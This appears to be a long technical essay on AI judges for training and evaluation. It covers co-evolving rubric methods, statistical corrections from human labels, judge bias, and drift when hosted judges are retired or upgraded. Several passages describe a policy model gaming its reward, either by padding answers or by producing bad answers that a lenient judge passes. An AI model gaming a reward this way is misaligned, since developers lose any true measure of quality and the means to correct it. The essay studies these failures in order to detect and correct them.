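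The best test of co-evolution itself is a comparison with a rubric writer that was trained first and then kept fixed. Co-evolution beats it by about one point, which may be within the range of chance. When Li and colleagues changed only the size of the judge, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, the policy's average score moved between 66.5 and 69.3 in no clear order. They report one figure for each setting and don't repeat the runs. Better rubrics also don't reliably produce better policies. In the variant that scored 69.5, only 23% of the rubrics had the required structure.

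Li and colleagues also trained a policy on a conventional frozen reward model. That model ranked test answers far more accurately than their judge did, but the policy averaged only 59.7. They suggest that a static standard can't adapt to a policy as it learns. But policies trained on rubrics from a fixed writer scored 66.7 or more, so a fixed standard can't be the whole explanation.

### Evidence from two other rubric methods

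Guan and colleagues at Alibaba provide better evidence for this view. In EvoRubric, the policy reads its current answers before writing new criteria for them. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant, and a frozen 120B model grades the answers. The method drops a criterion once every answer satisfies it, but keeps a set of base criteria throughout. A rubric gets a higher reward if its criteria are valid and separate the current answers, and if its scores agree with those from other proposed rubrics. The reward does not depend on the assumption that newer answers are better.

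The researchers trained each version three times and evaluated it on medical, writing and science questions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge from a different model family.

| Training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubrics | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Changing rubrics from an untrained writer | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Fixed rubrics still produced more than half of the total improvement. Letting the rubrics change added almost nothing while the model that wrote them stayed the same. A further gain of two to three points came when that model was trained too, but the full method also added checks and a memory of earlier criteria, which may account for some of that gain.

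DynamicRubric, from Wang and colleagues, adapts even more closely to the policy. For each set of candidate answers, it writes a new list of weighted yes-or-no questions to distinguish between them. According to the abstract, this 8B system gave a policy better supervision than a 70B reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235B model. WeChat Search uses a model trained this way to answer tens of millions of requests a day, which shows the method is practical, but the abstract doesn't show how much of the model's performance comes from the changing rubrics.

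### Errors that the judge and the policy share

When one model both answers and judges, it may fail to notice its own mistakes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the current policy would write it. If a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, the wrong answer earns about 1.1 more (the logarithm of 0.6/0.2), and training on that reward makes the error more likely. A model prompted to judge its own answers is less extreme, since it can sometimes recognise a mistake in an answer it was likely to write, but nothing outside the model corrects the mistakes it misses.

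EvoLM's rubrics carry a similar risk because they contain answers. If the model wrongly calculates the rectangle's area as 140, it may also put 140 in the rubric. The small judge will then reward responses that give 140.

Separate weights for the rubric writer would reduce this risk. When Li and colleagues tried that, the policy's average was again 69.3, so the separation seems to have no drawback except the extra memory it needs. But the two models may still make the same errors if they start from the same weights. Checkable tasks offer a stronger safeguard, but only against errors that a program can detect. EvoRubric's frozen verifier can't drift along with the policy, but it misses the errors that the initial policy would miss. If a fixed standard does fall behind an improving policy, this verifier should eventually fall behind too.

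### When newer answers are not better

EvoLM counts the newer answer as the better one, which assumes that training has improved the policy. Suppose the policy has instead started to pad its answers, as Yuan and colleagues' model may have done. Newer answers are then longer than older ones, and a criterion such as "explains every point fully, with examples" separates them well. The rubric writer is rewarded for that criterion, the policy learns to write even more, and the criterion separates the next pairs even better. The same could happen with any habit that grows during training, including a harmful one.

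In practice, EvoLM doesn't depend heavily on this rule. Li and colleagues tried two other ways to make pairs. In one, the model guesses which question a good answer was responding to, then answers the guessed question, and the rubric should favour the original answer. In the other, the model answers once with a rubric in view and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. Each method alone led to an average of 68.6, compared with 69.3 for pairs of newer and older answers. (The paper describes a mixture of all three as its default, but its ablation table credits the 69.3 to dated pairs alone and gives the mixture 67.8.)

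The rubrics also picked up some real differences in quality. On health questions, the judge using them ranked 58.4% of pairs in the same order as expert-written rubrics, compared with 52.5% when it used GPT-4.1's rubrics. On research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 51.0%. The rubrics are therefore better than GPT-4.1's with this small judge, but they are still far from reliable, since guessing would give about 50%.

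The replay buffer gives limited protection because it compares current answers only with those from the last 20 to 100 steps, so a habit that grows slowly can go undetected. The labels also still depend on when each answer was produced. Saved answers would be more useful with fixed human labels. A developer could test every new rubric on this anchor set and reject any that ranked the answers worse than the previous rubric did.

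### Scores that no longer compare

A changing judge gives up the main advantage of a frozen one, that a score means the same thing in January and June. One of EvoLM's test questions asks for a 500-word article with three titled sections, each containing a set number of placeholders. At step 100, the rubric gave 10% of the weight to the word count. By step 1,000, its three criteria covered the sections and placeholders but not the length, even though the user had explicitly asked for 500 words. A 900-word article would lose a tenth of its score under the earlier rubric and nothing under the later one. Because the weights changed, no conversion can make the old scores comparable with the new ones.

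A changing judge is less of a problem for training than for reporting. In EvoLM, the eight answers to a question compete only with one another, under the same rubric, so training doesn't require January's scores to be comparable with June's. In DynamicRubric, even two sets of answers from the same day get different rubrics. Developers therefore can't rely on the training scores to tell whether the June policy is better than the January one.

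Supporters of co-evolving judges answer that developers who train with a changing judge should measure progress with a separate test that stays fixed. For this test in their own work, Li and colleagues use 12 standard benchmarks, Guan and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4.

The fixed test has to stay out of training, or the policy will learn to exploit its errors. Even then, a language model used as the test has its own biases. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 may have preferred longer answers, so the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. They ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4 had.

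## The case for human labels as the reference, with a fixed judge as the helper

A developer can use a judge without trusting it. People label a small random sample of answers, and the judge scores the same sample along with thousands of others. Comparing the human and judge labels on the sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the developer can correct for it. On this view, human labels define what counts as a good answer, and the judge only extends them to more answers.

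A frozen judge helps because a measurement of its errors stays valid. If a developer uses human labels to measure the judge's errors in January and the judge changes in March, the developer has to run the new judge on the labelled answers before using the labels again. This takes little work because the human labels are still good, but the developer has to know that the judge changed (rescoring an anchor set is one way to find out). A co-evolving judge would need a new run after every update.

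### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard method. They apply it to many statistics, but for an average it comes down to

corrected mean = judge's mean on N answers + mean of (human − judge) on n labelled answers

with a variance of about

var(judge)/N + var(human − judge)/n

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a further 200 random answers, people and the judge give these labels:

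| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 146 | 2 | 148 |
| People fail | 18 | 34 | 52 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge passes 16 more answers than people do, which is 8% of the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. The two disagree on 20 answers, which gives the difference a variance of 20/200 − 0.08² = 0.0936. The standard error is therefore √(0.16/10,000 + 0.0936/200), or about 0.022.

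The human labels alone would give a pass rate of 0.74 with a standard error of 0.031. Without the judge, the developer would need about 400 human labels instead of 200 to reduce that error to 0.022. Halving the number of human labels is also the most that theory allows when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled answers, so having the judge score 100,000 answers instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 0.0220 to 0.0217.

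The method assumes nothing about how the judge works or how good it is. A bad judge only makes the interval wider. In six scientific applications, from protein structure to deforestation, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues needed 15% to 60% fewer labels to establish a result than with labels alone. None of the predictors in those applications was a language model judging answers, so the range is only a rough guide.

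With a very poor judge, this correction can be noisier than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by weighting the judge by an amount chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.83 and the estimate becomes 0.723, so the weighting matters little when the judge is decent.

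### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Another method uses the kinds of mistakes the judge makes. In the table it passes 98.6% of the answers that people pass and 34.6% of those that people fail. If the true pass rate is p, the judge's pass rate should be

0.986 × p + 0.346 × (1 − p)

Setting this equal to 0.80 and solving gives p = 0.71. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

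The estimate is noisier than the earlier one because solving for p means dividing by the gap between the two rates (0.64 here), which magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The standard error is about 0.032, so the judge adds no precision to the 200 human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that prediction-powered inference had less bias and more efficient intervals than Rogan–Gladen across a wide range of settings.

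Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same labels for a purely human evaluation. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often when the true pass rate is far from 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

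Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a policy fails too often. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the error rates into a test for this. Suppose the developer will release the policy only if people would fail fewer than 35% of its answers. The judge fails 65.4% of the answers that people fail (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 1.4% of the answers that people pass (its false-positive rate, or FPR). For a policy exactly at the limit, the judge's failure rate would be

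FPR + (TPR − FPR) × 0.35 = 0.238

Both rates are estimated from a small sample, so the test lowers the cut-off to allow for error in them. Here the cut-off falls to 19.8%, which keeps the chance of approving a policy at the limit to about 5%. The judge fails 20.0% of the 10,000 answers, so the policy narrowly misses approval. A test on the 200 human labels alone would have approved it, because people failed 26%, below that test's cut-off of 29.5%.

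If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 23.1% and the policy would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap". They also prove a condition for their test to beat using human labels alone. The judge in the example doesn't meet it, but one that caught 90% of bad answers and wrongly failed 5% of good ones would.

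Their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers support this. The test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but methods based on prediction-powered inference usually outperformed it, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept the test's lower power because the two rates help a developer choose between judges. Prediction-powered inference seems the better default when the goal is only to estimate a pass rate.

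### When a judge's bias can be identified

All of these corrections need human labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that developers can't remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, by estimating it from the judge's own comparisons alone, unless they make a further assumption.

They start from the natural model, in which the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is

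σ( θ_a − θ_b + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ )

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order of a pair reveals κ, but nothing in the comparisons reveals c.

If a judge's bias adds 2 points to elaborate answers, an elaborate answer of quality 2 leads a terse one of quality 3 by 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. It would have the same lead with an unbiased judge if its quality were really 4, since 4 − 3 = 1. The same adjustment works for every elaborate answer, so the two explanations predict identical verdicts on every pair. In 48 sets of real comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that changing the assumed bias made no difference to how well the model fitted, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help.

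Fitting this model still produces a value for the bias, but only if we assume that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. Any advantage they have then counts as bias. Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true.

| Data set | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor pairs | Agreement with human labels | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Manual pairs | Agreement with human labels | 63% | 80% |
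| LLMBar, Natural pairs | Agreement with human labels | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Share of the best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Share of the two best answers found | 58% | 52% |

In LLMBar's adversarial Neighbor and Manual pairs, the worse answer looks more attractive. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of the Neighbor pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting helped a lot. On the Natural pairs, the judge chose the longer answer about as often as people did, and there was nothing to gain from the correction. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so removing the judge's preference for length removed real information about quality. The same happened with Nectar, although its reference rankings come from GPT-4, not people.

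The contrast is imperfect evidence because Xu and colleagues fitted the LLMBar correction to human labels but relied on the assumption for SummEval and Nectar. A correction fitted to labels on SummEval would probably not have adjusted for length. Their simulations are better evidence because they use one method throughout. In the simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and elaboration grew, and the correction became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

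In one of their two solutions, the developer writes the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and has the judge compare them. Both versions have the same quality, so any preference measures c directly. This works well if the elaboration adds nothing useful, as in their experiment. If readers find the elaborate version more useful, the comparison still measures the judge's preference correctly but doesn't show that the preference is a bias.

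The other option is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected judge agrees with them at least as well as the raw judge does. With 10 or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials used only 60 independent sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is cautious, and even with 40 labels it applied the correction in only 59% of the trials where the length preference was spurious.

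When human labels are the reference, a judge's preference for length therefore counts as a bias only where it differs from people's own preference. If people are too easily impressed by long answers, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues' summaries suggest they may be, a judge corrected to match them will be too. A developer who wants to remove that shared preference needs a different reference, such as experts who check the facts.

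### A new policy needs new labels

The labels measure the judge's error on the answers people saw. During training the policy's answers change, and the old correction may no longer fit. Suppose a developer keeps using the 200 labels from the worked example on a later checkpoint:

| Later checkpoint | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Old average gap | Old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers, same judge error rates | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
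| No better, but judge passes 60% of bad answers | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the old gap of 0.08 is too large because the policy now writes fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. The Rogan–Gladen correction accounts for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it because, as they show, it stays unbiased when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

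Training can easily break that condition, because a policy gains reward by producing bad answers that the judge passes. In the second row, the policy produces more of these answers and has not improved. Both corrections still show an improvement, and Rogan–Gladen shows the larger one.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the correct answers are known. Gemma 3 was better by 4.8 percentage points, but two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, both rated it worse by more than 11 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points, and neither confidence interval came near zero.

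The judges' accuracy depended on which model's answers they graded. Mistral Large passed Qwen's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than Qwen's incorrect ones, but the gap was only 9 points for Gemma, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma's answers carried almost no information. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead roughly threefold, at about 14 points. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically equal, PPI++ with separate labels estimated a difference within one point of zero, while using shared error rates still produced a false and statistically significant gap.

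Two checkpoints of one policy are more alike than models from two companies, so an old correction should last longer during training than it did here. But the checkpoints differ in exactly the way that training on the judge's scores encourages, so a developer can't assume the correction still holds.

Checking whether a judge's correction holds for a new policy takes fairly few labels. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a correction on one policy, then label a small sample from each new policy to test whether the average remaining error is zero. If it isn't, they refit the correction or decline to report an absolute score. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, the correction carried over to three other policies. It overstated the average quality of a fourth, deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, and the test detected the error. Their reference labels came from GPT-5,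 so the experiment shows that the procedure works but doesn't show that any judge matches human ratings.

A deliberately unhelpful policy is an easy case. With the variances in the worked example, a developer needs about 145 labels to measure the average gap to within 5 percentage points, and about 900 to measure it to within 2. Labelling 150 answers from each of 26 weekly checkpoints would take only 3,900 labels, so a developer can realistically check every checkpoint for large failures, but probably not for small ones.

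### When the reference moves

Fresh human labels bring back the drift that frozen judges were meant to remove. If this month's raters fail 5% more of the answers than last month's would have, the corrected pass rate falls by the full 5 points, because the correction formula treats human labels as the truth.

As in trend scoring, if people relabel an anchor set along with each new batch, the developer can correct for their drift before using the new labels to correct the judge. Measured drift in human raters is often modest, so the developer may be able to ignore it.

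Disagreement between people is harder to handle. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that raters either agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Feng and colleagues note that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate their test produces, and that labels on subjective matters such as safety are noisy. The interval around the corrected score reflects only sampling error, so it can be narrow even if the wrong people did the labelling.

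### A corrected average leaves the rewards alone

The biggest limitation is that these methods correct an average, but a policy trains on individual scores. In the worked example, the correction lowers the pass rate by 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 from every reward would not affect training. The 18 bad answers that the judge passed would still get the same reward as the good ones, so the policy would learn to write more like them.

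Human labels used in this way can therefore show a developer when the judge's scores are rising but quality is not, and so when to stop training or change the judge, but they don't remove the incentive that caused the problem.

In principle, each answer's score can be corrected individually. Landesberg and Narayan learn a function that predicts the reference label from the judge's score and, optionally, other features such as length. If length were included and the function were used as a reward, it would reward length only to the extent that people value it. But they use the function only for evaluation, and it can correct only for features the developer included, so a policy in training could exploit the others.

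### Which answers people should label

The simplest way to bring human labels into the training signal is to have people label some of the training pairs and a judge label the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide the pairs. They collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on any given mixture. Reward models trained on the mixture with the best predicted performance did better than those trained on either kind of label alone, and the approach also worked on three other data sets. They also found that human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests.

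Another approach is to let a model label everything and have people check the labels most likely to be wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model, the critic, picks out those labels. If the first model is 85% accurate, then with a perfect critic, people would need to check only the other 15%. Real critics miss some errors, so the paper recommends checking more. Checking an extra 10% nearly closed the remaining gap in performance on four of six data sets and narrowed it on the other two.

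*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* instead uses the AI judge as the better authority. It starts with a reward model trained on human preferences, which is fast but unreliable on unfamiliar answers, and uses a slower, stronger AI judge when the reward model is unsure. Supporters of a human reference would want a person to rate those uncertain answers.

Routing conflicts with the corrections described earlier, which need a random sample. If people label only the answers that look doubtful, they will overestimate how often the judge is wrong on the rest. A developer who routes answers should therefore also have people label some answers chosen at random.

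Stratified sampling combines some of the benefits of human labels and a fixed judge. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) group answers by how confident the judge is, have people label a sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. The weighting lets them label more answers in the groups where the verdict is least certain without distorting the total. They also restrict the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. The restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% on its own and up to about 30% when combined with grouping, mostly when labels were scarce.

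How many answers people should label depends on the relative cost. From the variance formula for the corrected mean, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to choose

n/N = √( var(human − judge)/var(judge) × cost of a judge score/cost of a human label )

In the worked example, if a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's score, people should label about 8 answers for every 100 the judge scores. The example's 200 human labels to 10,000 judge scores makes sense only if a human label costs nearly 1,500 times as much.

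## Whether a frozen judge stays the same

A developer who compares January's scores with June's, or who uses old human labels to correct a judge, relies on the judge staying the same. If the developer keeps a copy of openly available weights, the judge changes only when somebody replaces the files. If the judge is a hosted model, the company that serves it decides when to update or withdraw it.

### Judges that companies withdraw

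The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its creators fine-tuned OpenAI's Curie model to judge whether answers were truthful and informative. OpenAI had taken Curie down by February 2024, so nobody could run those judges any more. *truthfulqa info judge llama2 7B*, the page for one of the replacements, describes how the research institute Ai2 trained new judges on Llama 2 7B, which anyone can download. TruthfulQA scores from before and after the switch come from different judges, and nobody can run the old judges on new answers to measure the difference.

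A dated model name doesn't guarantee that a judge stays the same. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company shut down gpt-4-1106-preview, a snapshot of GPT-4, on 26 March 2026. (The page also lists the model for shutdown in October 2026, but *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, points out that it was already gone in March.) Microsoft, which offered the same snapshot, announced in *model retirements* that it would upgrade customers' copies to a version of GPT-4o, starting no sooner than March 2025. On the automation platform Make, requests for the old model now go to GPT-4.1, and the menu may still display the old name, according to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*. A developer who used the snapshot as a judge on Make would have kept receiving scores, but from a different model and without an error message.

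Some of the judges in the studies described earlier will also be shut down soon. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 14 January 2027, three months after announcing it, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. A GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 will last until December 2026. Those 16 months are long enough for one training project, but too short for a record that spans several generations of a policy.

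Researchers can lose a judge in the middle of a study. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 hosted models score student essays, first in Portuguese and then in English. Between the two rounds, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and refused further requests, so the study has no English scores from that judge.

### Different scores from identical calls

Even if nobody replaces the model, it may score the same answer differently on two calls. A model's output often varies even at temperature 0. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next word, so in theory its output should be the same every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*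 (2026) cites research that traces such differences to numerical causes.

One main cause is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if you add from left to right, because 100.4 rounds down each time. If you add the two small numbers first, it comes to 101.

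These rounding differences matter mostly when the model gives two or more options similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of processor and found that they barely affected word probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026) similarly describes the variation left at temperature 0 as limited to the few items where two options are nearly tied. A judge that gives a 6 and a 7 almost equal probability may therefore change its score by a whole point because of what other customers happened to send. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as in direct RLAIF, reduces the problem. If the probability of a 7 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the averaged score rises by only 0.02.

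In Sunkavalli's study, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 made one of the cheaper judges completely repeatable, but removed only 44% to 61% of the variance between runs for the more expensive ones. Every judge's average score moved by less than 10 points on a 1,000-point scale, so this variation is mostly noise and does little harm to an average over many answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that developers who run the model themselves can remove it with software that produces identical output whatever the batch, though this has drawbacks.

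### Three upgrades and 348 proposals

Replacing a judge with its successor has much larger effects. Zhang and Yang measured these effects in three pairs of openly available models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The judges scored 348 proposals for machine-learning research, which the researchers had derived from conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and the other 300 formed the wider pool. The researchers fixed the prompts and analysis in advance, so any difference between an old and a new judge's scores came from the weights or from sampling noise.

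The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, so a higher number means the judge tells them apart better.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Separation | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (unclear) | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
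| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. The Qwen result alone shows that it does not hold in general. Gemma's shift towards strictness is uncertain, because the interval for the wider pool (−0.03 to 0.26) includes zero and the result on the anchors was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

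A developer who looked only at Gemma's small average change would miss large shifts in opposite directions. The new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its output still depended on the proposals' content, and it failed only at converting its assessment into a number. It wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when asked to list defects instead of giving a score, it listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones.

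The upgrade may not explain all of the 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30%, because the old version's selection already varied between runs. When Mistral-Small 3.1 scored the pool a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. The new version's selection changed by only 3%, mainly because a fixed rule broke its many ties the same way each time. Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrade added 14 percentage points to the average of those two figures, which implies a total turnover of about 34%. The gap between 34% and 59% probably reflects how the analyses handled ties, since 86% of pairs were tied. Upgrading added 12 points to the ordinary variation for Qwen and 35 for Gemma, so Gemma's order changed the most on this measure.

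The old and new versions may have disagreed because the new judges knew more. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals it was asked about, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The lists barely narrowed the gap between versions, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much. The relevant facts came from a language model and included few of the flaws that reviewers had found, so expert notes might narrow the gap more.

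In Sunkavalli's essay study, all five changes of version also shifted the average score, two upwards and three downwards. From Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, scores rose by 45 points out of 1,000, and from 4.5 to 4.6 they fell by 133. As a share of the scale, that fall is about three times the uncertain rise that Zhang, Wang and Chen found when 63 researchers rated the same idea twice. The two studies used different tasks, and the hosting company may have changed other software along with the model. Even so, a developer who replaces human raters with a hosted judge to avoid drift may end up with more of it by accepting every upgrade.

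### Which repair fits which change

A developer who knows that only the origin has moved can convert the old scores to the new scale. Qwen comes closest to this case, but a formula fitted on 24 anchors overcorrected and left a gap of about the same size in the other direction. Formulas fitted on 40 proposals from the wider pool typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. Even a formula fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of the differences in how far individual proposals' scores had moved. Conversion can therefore correct the average, but it is a poor way to estimate the score the new judge would have given a single answer.

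If the order has changed, the developer has to rescore the old answers with the new judge or keep the old judge. For Gemma, every conversion that Zhang and Yang tried predicted the new scores worse than the unconverted old scores did. If the new judge has lost resolution, neither conversion nor rescoring helps, and the developer shouldn't use it in that form.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to find out which case applies before the new judge scores anything important. The developer has it score anchors from the same field, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed, and checks three things in order:

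1. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or separation is below 0.30, the new judge has lost resolution.
2. If the old and new judges' rankings agree less than each judge's rankings agree with its own on a repeat, the order has changed.
3. If the judges disagree about more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, the developer should convert the scores.

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of the data, then tried them on two pairs of hosted models, and the audit recommended conversion for both. They checked the result for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 220 more proposals. The newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the larger set, so the anchors got the direction of the difference right but understated its size. Conversion reduced disagreement about which proposals to accept from 33% to 19%.

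This trial didn't really test the second check. Rankings by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 correlated at 0.85, while repeated rankings by the same model correlated at about 0.9. By the second check, the order had changed and the developer should have rescored instead of converting. The three open-weight upgrades also fail this check, including Qwen's, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change of origin. Rescoring after any upgrade therefore seems safest, and it costs little with a machine judge if the developer has saved the old answers.

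### The prompt is part of the judge

Zhang and Yang also reworded the instructions to Mistral-Small 3.2 without changing their meaning. The standard deviation of its scores on the anchors rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, and the share of anchors that received the most common score fell from 90% to 65%. The old version's standard deviation fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.87. Changing the temperature did not restore the spread under the original wording.

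A developer who pinned the weights of Mistral-Small 3.2 and later tidied up the prompt would have changed the judge considerably. The recovery was only partial, so the wording explains only part of the collapse.

A judge's behavior also depends on the kind of task. On 48 pieces of computer code, half of them with a bug, the same Mistral model used its scale normally, giving its most common score to only 31% of the pieces. Qwen's shift towards leniency, which was clear on research proposals, nearly vanished on code. An audit on one kind of task therefore can't show that a judge is reliable on another. This is also a problem for a frozen judge if the mix of requests changes during training, because a judge that works well on code may give nearly every essay the same score.

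### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

The audit helps a developer who knows a new version has arrived. When a hosted model changes without notice, the developer sees only that scores have fallen, and can't tell whether the answers or the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set to tell which it was. Li designed the method for products in use, but a developer could apply it to successive checkpoints of a policy.

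The judge scores a sample of new answers. After every fifth answer, it also rescores one item drawn at random from 200 anchors with fixed human labels. The product never writes the anchors, so changes in the product's quality don't affect their scores. If the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

To decide what chance allows, Li uses a betting scheme. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets, each time the judge rescores an anchor, that it has become harsher:

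new stake = old stake × ( 1 + λ × ( baseline gap − current gap ) )

The gap is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which the scheme sets from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the current gap equals the baseline on average and the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. There are ten such gamblers, one for each direction on each of the five qualities being scored. Li raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

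If the judge becomes harsher by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap falls by 0.1. With λ at 1, the stake then grows by 10% at each anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 new answers. Real scores are noisy, so the number of anchors needed varies.

A similar scheme watches for a fall in the scores of new answers. The two alarms together give one of three verdicts:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none".
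- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the other alarm, the verdict is "judge".
- If the alarm for new answers goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that window, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product has changed.

The window is there because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, and may set off that alarm first. A wider window delays a "system" verdict but allows more time to detect from the anchors that the judge caused the drop.

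Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after the switch. On a second data set, of summaries, it identified the judge in 50 of 60 runs and detected no change in the other 10. The results depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 answers, the method caught the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on either data set.

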